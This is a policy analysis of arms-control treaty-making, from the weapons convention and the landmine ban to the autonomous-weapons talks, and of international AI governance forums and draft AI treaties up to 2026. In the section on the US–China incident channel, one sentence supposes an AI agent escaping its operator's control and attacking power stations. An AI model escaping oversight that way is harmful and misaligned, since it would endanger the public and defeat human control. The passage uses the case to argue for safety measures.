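In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) used the same database to examine 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties' own inspectors did the checking in 95 per cent of cases. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international organisation 47 per cent of the time, partly because hundreds of states cannot easily inspect one another. Such organisations were also eight or nine times as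 likely to use remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras. All ten promises not to interfere with another state's satellites and other sensors were in two-party treaties.

These counts cover only what governments wrote into their treaties, so they don't show whether anyone obeyed them. Comparing violations of treaties with and without inspectors would not settle that either. Governments insist on inspectors when they expect cheating, which would make inspected treaties look worse than they are. States also admit inspectors more readily when they have little to hide, which would bias the comparison the other way.

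## Consensus and ways around it, from landmines to autonomous weapons, 1980 to 2026

Whether a treaty has inspectors or penalties depends partly on the voting rule of the forum where governments negotiate it. If a forum has 128 members and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, the proposal has only a 28 per cent chance of passing under a consensus rule. Under a two-thirds rule, it could pass with 42 members against it.

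Real objections are less random, because the same few governments tend to make them. The others weaken a text in advance to satisfy these governments. But consensus also gives powerful states a reason to attend, since nobody can outvote them.

### A framework with protocols

Governments adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 parties make decisions by consensus. The main treaty, the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), is a framework, and separate protocols contain the rules for particular weapons. A state that joins must accept at least two of them. The five current protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind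 after a war.

The parties to the convention adopted the consensus rule for their own meetings. The convention's text does not mention consensus, and Article 8 lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. At their meetings, the parties usually hand a subject to a group of government experts with a mandate for a year or more. When the mandate runs out, the parties must agree by consensus to renew it, which gives opponents another chance to weaken or end the work.

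The CCW has no inspectorate. A party can leave on one year's notice, but if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the conflict ends.

### The ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995 a CCW conference in Vienna banned blinding laser weapons, which no army had yet used widely. Soldiers already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and several countries had worked on lasers that could destroy an enemy's eyesight. Sweden and Switzerland had pushed for a ban since 1986.

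The protocol, printed in the United Nations' *Final Document* (1996), prohibits the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It also bans transferring such weapons to anyone, but parties may still make and own them. When using other lasers, parties must take feasible precautions against blinding people. An army can therefore use a rangefinder that might injure someone by accident, or a "dazzler" that blinds for a few seconds.

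This narrow wording helped make agreement possible, because armies could keep every laser they valued. A weapon that only blinded people offered little that a rifle did not, and no government had yet built an industry or a battle plan around one. The United States had resisted a ban but changed its policy in September 1995, shortly before the conference. Its forces depended heavily on pilots and on soldiers with optical sights, so they had much to lose if cheap blinding lasers spread, and a Chinese company had begun advertising a portable one that year.

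The ban appears to have held. It shows that governments can act before a weapon is widely used, but it is weak evidence that they would give up a weapon their generals badly wanted.

### Canada leaves the room

Governments at the Vienna conference could not agree on landmines, which by common estimates were killing or injuring more than 20,000 people a year, most of them civilians. The conference resumed in Geneva in January and April 1996, and on 3 May it adopted a revised protocol that still let armies lay anti-personnel mines. The mines had to contain enough metal for a detector to find. Any laid outside a fenced and guarded minefield also had to destroy or disable themselves, so that no more than one in a thousand still worked after 120 days. Governments could postpone some of these rules for nine years. The protocol set no time limit on mines inside fenced and guarded minefields, although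 fences and guards often disappear during a war.

That October, Canada invited governments that favoured a complete ban to a meeting in Ottawa. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty. Austria drafted the text, and a coalition of campaigners helped recruit governments. Only states that had endorsed the goal of a total ban could take full part in the final negotiations in Oslo, where a two-thirds majority could adopt the text.

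In Oslo, the United States demanded an exception for Korea, a delay of up to nine years, permission to keep certain mines packaged with anti-tank weapons, and a right to withdraw in wartime. It could have blocked the treaty in the CCW until it got these terms, but in Oslo the other governments refused them, and the United States did not sign. In December 1997, 122 states signed the Ottawa treaty, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, though they can ask for more time to clear them.

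Norway repeated the method after CCW members failed to agree in 2006 to negotiate limits on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Supporters of a nuclear weapons ban used the UN General Assembly instead, where a majority vote opened negotiations in 2017.

| Treaty | Separate talks began | Text adopted | Members | Main absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | October 1996 | September 1997 | About 160 | United States, Russia, China, India |
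| Cluster munitions | February 2007 | May 2008 | 112 | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Nuclear weapons | March 2017 | July 2017 | More than 70 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

### What a ban achieves without the major powers

Members of the Ottawa treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and similar explosives fell by about two-thirds between 1999 and 2013, before new wars pushed them up again. The treaty may also have influenced non-members. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Russia, which also never joined, has mined large areas of Ukraine.

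Many of the states that joined the mine ban had little use for mines, so the treaty was "shallow" for them in Downs and colleagues' sense. It still did a great deal of good, because dozens of states with smaller armies had laid mines and many of them joined. By contrast, none of the nine states with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban, and nearly all its members had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire any. Supporters hope the ban will make nuclear weapons less respectable, but it has not yet led any state to dismantle a warhead. A ban on the most advanced AI would face much the same problem if the United States and China stayed out, since their companies build most of the leading models.

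A weak agreement that includes the major powers can also have drawbacks. In 2011 the United States backed a CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. It argued that the protocol would cover countries with most of the world's stocks. About 50 governments objected, mainly because they thought a new treaty permitting cluster munitions would undermine the 2008 ban. They blocked the protocol, which left the largest owners with no specific limits on these weapons.

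Leaving the major powers out also made the mine ban harder to sustain. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five border Russia and argued that they could not give up a weapon that a hostile neighbour was using in Ukraine. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025.

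The treaty's withdrawal clause may have encouraged them to leave early. Withdrawal takes six months, and a state that is at war when the six months end must remain until the conflict is over. Ukraine was already at war and could not lawfully leave, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty. Several members objected that the treaty does not allow suspension. The wartime rule was meant to keep states from abandoning the ban when they were most tempted to, but it gives a government that fears war a reason to withdraw while it is still at peace.

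### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person intervening, under the CCW in 2014. The talks soon produced principles but no rules. According to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, governments affirmed in 2019 that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions about using them. In 2021 they could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

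In 2023 the parties told an expert group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The parties could thus continue the work without deciding whether it would lead to a treaty. The group's Dutch chairman then circulated successive drafts for three years.

Liu (2025) wrote in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the main disputes were over how to define the weapons and how to keep them under human control. A blinding laser could be defined by what it was designed to do, but autonomy may be only a software setting, since the same drone can wait for an operator's approval or attack on its own.

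The group finally agreed on a definition in September 2026. It covers one or more weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target, causing death, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". The chairman said the new wording meant the same thing, but EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the change matters. For example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not functionally integrated with it if the battery could fire without the station, but the two might well be "operating together".

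Modern armies make the problem harder by linking many sensors, computers and weapons in one network. One drone may spot a target, a distant computer may confirm it, and whichever launcher is closest may fire, so the parts that make up the "weapon" can change from one attack to the next. EJIL: Talk! adds that because the definition depends on what a system can do, governments might have to put equipment that is not itself a weapon through the legal review required for new weapons.

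### How much human control?

Most governments in the talks accepted that people should keep some control, but they disagreed about how much the text should demand. In 2025 they debated the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The phrase lets the required level of control vary, because there is less time to approve a ship's defence against incoming missiles than a planned air strike. It could also let a commander claim that almost any level of control was appropriate.

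The final report affirms that complying with international law requires human judgement and control. After objections from Russia, the United States and others, the group cut references to ethics and to the weapons' design and development, as well as requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), relaying a Washington Post investigation, reports that a passage calling for a person to review targets chosen by AI before a strike was also removed. These cuts took out much of the detail that an outsider could have used to judge whether a government was respecting the principle of human control.

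These changes were made on the last day, in a closed meeting without UN cameras or outside observers. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the number of diplomats that other delegations had, and the smaller teams could not keep up with the edits. A state with too few staff may miss changes it would have objected to, even though a consensus rule gives every state the same power to object.

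Some of the deleted passages resembled the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. But in June 2026 President Donald Trump had ordered officials to revise that directive within 90 days, and by late September they had not published a new version. The American government may not have wanted to accept international wording that its own forces might soon abandon. It had been less reluctant about nuclear weapons in 2024, agreeing with China that humans should control decisions to use them.

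Russia and the United States both say that existing law covers autonomous weapons, and they prefer voluntary guidelines. American officials have also argued that automation could make attacks more accurate and spare civilians. Both countries are developing the weapons and so have an interest in avoiding limits, but the argument about accuracy may still be right. That argument would justify allowing autonomous weapons that proved accurate, but it is a poor reason to delete a requirement that they be reliable.

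### The votes in New York and the decision in Geneva

Supporters of a treaty used the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, to show how few governments opposed them. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, with the United States in favour and Russia against. On 29 October 2026 an Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to move to negotiations. This time the United States voted against, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Such votes put pressure on opponents but cannot bind the CCW.

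The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow the expert group. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days a year and a draft by 2028. Most participants supported negotiating a binding protocol by then.

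Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day. On the last night, supporters of a treaty kept softening their text to win over Russia and the United States. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the changes. Supporters replaced the "protocol" with an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding parts but would be presumed to be a protocol, then dropped that presumption. At about two in the morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The Russian delegation objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head reportedly said that his government had not authorised him to accept any negotiations. By half past three, both phrases were gone. Løvold's newsletter belongs to an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press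 also reported that the talks had ended in a softened agreement.

On 21 November 2026 the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding or whether it would prohibit anything. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. The agreement does at least give governments a deadline and a task beyond discussion, but any party can still block a binding instrument when the deadline comes.

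The delay also makes autonomous weapons less like blinding lasers. Armies have already used some drones that can find and strike targets on their own, although these are not yet widespread. By 2028 more countries may have factories, training and war plans that depend on such drones, which would give them more reason to object to a ban.

Transformer argues that governments have treated a binding treaty as the only alternative to doing nothing. Voluntary standards could cover testing or operator training, and the United States might accept them. But the September deletions were from a non-binding report, so dropping the demand for a treaty would not by itself settle the disagreement over what the rules should say.

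Supporters of a binding treaty could also start negotiations without the objectors' consent. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommends using Article 8 of the CCW, under which 65 parties could have a negotiating conference called without consensus. By September, 70 parties had said they were ready to negotiate, though some might hesitate to call a conference over the objections of the United States and Russia. Article 8 also requires new protocols to be adopted "in the same manner as this Convention", and opponents could argue that this means by consensus. The General Assembly could avoid that problem by opening its own negotiations, as it did for the nuclear ban. A treaty made there would probably not include Russia, the United States or Israel, but it could still bind many of the countries that might buy their weapons.

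## Governments negotiate on AI, 2023 to 2026

The talks on autonomous weapons cover one use of AI. Since 2023 governments have also discussed AI as a whole, in several forums with different members and rules. The official talks have produced one broad treaty, mainly about human rights. Private groups have drafted treaties that would limit the most powerful AI systems.

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Main results | Binding? |
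|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | 28 countries and the EU in 2023, about 90 countries and organisations in 2026 | Each government chooses whether to sign a declaration | Declarations, testing institutes, company promises | No |
| Council of Europe convention | European states, the EU and some others | Each state chooses whether to ratify | A treaty on AI and human rights | Yes, for parties once in force |
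| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | The experts write the reports | First report, July 2026 | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, companies, researchers and campaigners | Discussion only | First meeting, July 2026 | No |
| US–China talks | The two governments | Mutual agreement | A dialogue and a planned channel for AI incidents | No |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | A ministerial statement; Britain proposes a compact for 2027 | No |

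### From Bletchley to Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The 28 countries that signed its declaration, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could do serious, "even catastrophic", harm. They set no limits on such models, but Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test them, and several other countries then did the same. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also began leading an international report on the risks.

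At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to decide what level of risk would be intolerable and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Each company chose its own level, and no government gained the power to check compliance. China did not sign the ministers' statement.

The declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025 was mostly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable. About 60 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and had too little about national security.

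The United States endorsed the declaration of the Delhi summit in February 2026, along with China and most other participants. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. But the declaration was about sharing the benefits of AI through voluntary cooperation and contained no rules, so the United States had little reason to refuse it.

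The number of signatures tripled between Bletchley and Delhi, while catastrophic risk went from the main topic to a minor one. This resembles the pattern Downs and colleagues found in arms control, where governments readily sign agreements that require little of them. The summits have one advantage over the autonomous weapons talks, because a government that objects to a declaration can refuse to sign it but cannot block it. However, the summits have no permanent staff to follow up on the promises, and each host can change the agenda.

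### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 members, separate from the European Union. Its AI convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess the risks of AI systems and give people a way to complain about harm.

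The exemptions cover much of what worries people about advanced AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. It is therefore unclear whether the convention would apply to a company that trained a very dangerous model and kept it in the laboratory.

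The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can either apply the convention's duties or deal with the risks in some other way. This was a compromise with the United States and others, which had wanted to limit the convention to the public sector.

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. More than a dozen states had signed by the end of 2025, but it was still not in force. President Donald Trump's opposition to international AI rules makes American ratification unlikely.

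Once the treaty is in force, each party must report on its compliance within two years of joining and periodically after that. Each party must also have a domestic body that oversees compliance. A conference of the parties can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. States are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation. People in the Council's member states can sometimes take an AI-related complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, but that right comes from an older treaty.

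The choice of negotiators also limited the convention's reach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts 11 participating states from outside the Council of Europe. Five were Latin American, and none came from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia, so neither China nor India helped write the convention.

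### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both include the countries missing from the European talks and deal only with non-military AI. The Assembly created them without a vote, but in February 2026 it voted on appointing the panel's 40 experts, with 117 countries in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

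The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven areas, from the progress of the technology to its effects on jobs, security and human rights. Its main warning is that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also described a dilemma for governments, which need scientific evidence to make good rules but may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

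The best-known body of this kind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help choose its questions and approve its summaries, and each round of reports takes six or seven years. The AI panel has to report every year, and governments do not approve what it writes. Tony Oweke negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he explains that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any way to influence the panel.

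A government that has approved a climate summary cannot easily dispute it later, whereas any government can disown the AI panel's findings. But an AI report that took six years would be useless by the time it appeared, and a government could use an approval process to remove an inconvenient finding. Most governments agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Oweke doubts that full independence is possible, because four of the 40 experts work mainly for big American technology firms.

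The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, co-chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The United Nations describes it as a place for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share lessons. Participants do not negotiate rules, and the co-chairs write a summary that no government has to accept. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, when the panel will have another report ready.

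The panel can show governments where limits might be needed, but unlike the parties to the Montreal Protocol, they have no treaty to tighten.

### A channel for AI incidents

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping took up the subject in 2026, when they met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November.

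The Washington summit produced the clearest result so far. China and the United States both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a further exchange by November and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Each government published its own list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

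The two governments did not agree on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had decided to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list refers only to AI. Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The new term could become a practical problem because "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, so a rule about superintelligence might not apply to today's models.

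In their passages on the channel, neither government explains what counts as an incident, who would make the call or whether either side must report anything. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons. A channel also helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

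Even so, a working channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an AI agent escaped its operator's control and began attacking Chinese power stations from American servers, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. An early call could explain what had happened and help the two governments shut the agent down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the summit's working groups for similar reasons, although the summit produced no major breakthrough. The two militaries also agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

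### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

The leaders met again for an hour on 19 November, the day of their joint declaration with President Vladimir Putin. That declaration does not mention AI. Most of what is known about the AI discussion comes from American officials speaking to television networks.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Trump: both leaders want at least "minimum guardrails" | Not mentioned |
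| Military decisions | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: both agreed that humans must be involved | Not mentioned |
| Human control of AI in general | Not reported as a separate point | Xi: AI must always remain under human control |
| Communication on AI risks | Announced in September | Xi: the two countries should strengthen it |

Trump told NBC about the guardrails but said the leaders had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Renshaw and Hunnicutt also cite only Trump as the source for the agreement on guardrails. The official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records Xi's call for human control but not Trump's agreement to it.

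Bessent described the military understanding on CNBC the next day, in two versions quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, which would cover a drone choosing a single target. In the second, the technology should not act alone in "major military actions", which might cover only the start of a large attack and leave most autonomous weapons unrestricted.

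The narrower version fits better with what the United States did in Geneva on the night of 20 November, when it helped weaken the text on autonomous weapons. It would also extend the 2024 understanding that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the new understanding would work. China's silence does not show that Bessent was wrong, because such summaries often leave things out. But it means that if China later acted differently, nobody could point to a Chinese promise that it had broken.

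The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the November meeting. In Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, a consultant in Shenzhen said that it was much easier to make progress on farm trade than on AI or chips. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, for 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

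- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit. The announcement included no compute threshold, right of inspection or penalty, and did not specify whether the compact would be legally binding. G20 agreements are normally political declarations.

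The G20 includes the United States, China and most other countries with large AI industries, so a compact there could cover nearly all the leading developers. But the group decides by consensus. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead on guardrails only with the support of the United States and China.

Britain also inherits a September 2026 statement, made by G20 ministers during the American presidency, that stressed national sovereignty in governing technology. The two texts could be made compatible by having each government require incident reports under its own law and appoint its own experts to check its own companies. Foreign inspectors would be much harder to reconcile with the September statement. But if each country checks only its own companies, the others have to trust the results, and the Soviet Union's false account of the Sverdlovsk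 outbreak shows how unreliable such assurances can be.

### What the governments want

On the day he spoke to Xi about guardrails, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He also said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). His officials argue that international rules would slow a technology that brings growth and medical advances, and that authoritarian governments would help write those rules. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Setting rules by UN vote also raises a question of fairness, because nearly 200 countries could regulate companies based mostly in two of them.

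This position allows for bilateral talks, which the US government has held. It is harder to reconcile with the danger that Trump himself acknowledged, because if an unsafe model in one country can cause harm in another, careful management at home does not protect Americans from models built abroad.

Beijing says the UN should have the central role. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, which the United States also supported, and a year later China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts Xi's call for safeguards at the September summit with Trump's resistance to curbs. This approach serves China's own interests, since it has many allies in the General Assembly and can use debates there to attack American chip controls. Its support for the UN has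 placed few limits on it so far, because neither of the new AI bodies can inspect a Chinese company. In Shenzhen, Xi urged China's neighbours to use AI more widely, so China is not asking for a general slowdown.

Developing countries want a say in the rules and a share of the benefits. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries had taken part in none of seven leading international initiatives on AI. The Global Dialogue's themes reflect developing countries' requests for computing power, training and open models. Supporters of an AI treaty have a practical reason to consider these requests, because a treaty that only restricted AI would offer very little to countries that have hardly any. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol both offered members help as well as restricting them.

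Countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Brazil have large markets or skilled regulators but no company at the frontier of AI. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 such "middle powers", counting the EU as one. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing severe risks, testing models, banning certain uses and reporting serious incidents. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost none of the public bodies that test models had the power to act on what they found.

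Anton Leicht, the policy analyst whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, thinks these countries should stop trying to control how American companies build AI and concentrate on how people use it. Others hope that the EU's AI rules will spread, as its privacy rules did. Sceptics answer that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give its European customers more paperwork. They are probably right about disclosure, but their argument is less convincing for safety measures built into the model during training, because making a separate, less safe version for other markets would cost more.

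Middle powers can also strengthen their own laws without waiting for the United States and China. They could give their testing institutes the right to demand access to models and to keep unsafe ones off their markets. An international agreement would need such national bodies anyway, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did.

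## What advocates bring to treaty talks, and the AI treaties they have drafted

The official talks have not produced a text that would limit the most powerful AI systems, so private groups have written their own. Only governments can sign a treaty, but outsiders have taken part in arms control since the 1950s. They had the most effect when they offered something officials lacked, such as measurements, contacts in a rival capital or evidence from a minefield.

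### Scientists across the Cold War

Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957 to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. Regular meetings followed and took the village's name. American and Soviet scientists attended as individuals, so they could try out ideas without committing their governments. Diplomats call such unofficial talks Track II diplomacy.

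In September 1962 American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations to help monitor a nuclear test ban. That December Khrushchev offered to accept three of these "black boxes" and two or three inspections a year. He believed an American negotiator had privately said that this many inspections would be enough, but Kennedy answered that the negotiator had mentioned eight to ten. The scientists had contributed a useful idea, but the two governments still disagreed about the number of inspections.

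Pugwash probably had more influence on missile defence. At a conference in India in 1964, American scientists argued that defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get past the other's defences. Soviet participants replied that defending people could not be harmful, and Premier Alexei Kosygin said much the same to President Lyndon Johnson in 1967. The scientists kept discussing the issue, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who studied Soviet records and interviewed participants, credits these contacts with helping to change Soviet thinking. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to want a limit, since the defences around Moscow worked poorly and the United States had begun building its own.

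Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders. Supporters often give it some credit for most of the main arms treaties of the 1960s and 1970s, but this is hard to check because many participants also advised their governments directly. Pugwash still brings experts together, and it published a collection of their views on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in time for the treaty's 2026 review conference (Pugwash, 2026).

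### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near each country's main nuclear test site. The Soviet Union had stopped testing the previous August and wanted the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly on the grounds that it could not verify a ban. By July American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 km from the Soviet test site.

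They found that the ground was quiet and the hard rock carried vibrations well, so instruments there could detect small explosions. This also helped explain why Washington had said that Moscow had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit set on underground tests by a 1974 treaty. American analysts had relied partly on experience in Nevada, where the rock absorbs more of the energy, so a lawful Soviet test could appear to exceed the limit. Other seismologists had already made this point, and in 1988 the two governments checked it by measuring each other's explosions at close range.

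The project showed that Moscow would admit foreign instruments, though the Americans had to switch them off during Soviet tests, which resumed in February 1987. Participants have claimed that the project opened the Soviet Union to inspection, but Mikhail Gorbachev had already offered on-site inspections in January 1986, and the project needed his government's approval. The environmental group made his offer easier to believe, but Reagan kept testing. The House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to stop paying for most tests, then dropped the measure in October.

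### The landmine campaign's evidence and wording

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Some cleared mines or fitted artificial limbs, so they knew the problem better than most diplomats. In 1991, two of the founding groups had estimated that one Cambodian in 236 was an amputee, mostly because of mines. The Red Cross then challenged the military argument for mines. A retired British brigadier reviewed 26 conflicts for it and found little evidence that anti-personnel mines had changed the outcome, and dozens of officers endorsed the study.

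The campaign also worked on the treaty's wording. The 1996 protocol on mines covered only those "primarily designed" to explode when a person came near. Campaigners and the Red Cross objected that an army could escape the rules by giving a mine a second purpose. The Ottawa treaty dropped "primarily" and instead specifically exempted anti-vehicle mines fitted with devices that stop people from moving them. Campaigners circulated their own draft, advised friendly governments such as Canada and Austria, and could speak but not vote at the final negotiations. Since 1999 they have published a yearly report on compliance, which partly makes up for the treaty's lack of inspectors.

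Drafts and conference records document this work, but they do not show that the campaign caused the ban. The ban may also have succeeded because many signatories had little to give up and Canada's foreign minister was willing to risk a separate negotiation. The campaign's evidence did not persuade the major military powers. AI advocates face a harder task because the governments they most need to persuade have the most to give up.

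### Two draft treaties for AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group, believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. It published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* online, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) revised it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group, proposes a "conditional" treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) set out in *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

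| | MIRI's revised draft | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Superintelligence, large training runs, and research that advances general AI or makes monitoring harder | Further development of a model that poses an unacceptable risk |
| Compute thresholds | Approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP; ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model | Safety audits above a level that national AI safety institutes would set and revise |
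| Membership | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Must include the United States and China |
| Institutions | A US–China council that decides by consensus, and a technical body | A network of safety institutes, perhaps with international inspectors |
| When limits end | No date, possibly decades; depends on progress in making AI safe | When the institutes accept that a particular model's risk is tolerable |

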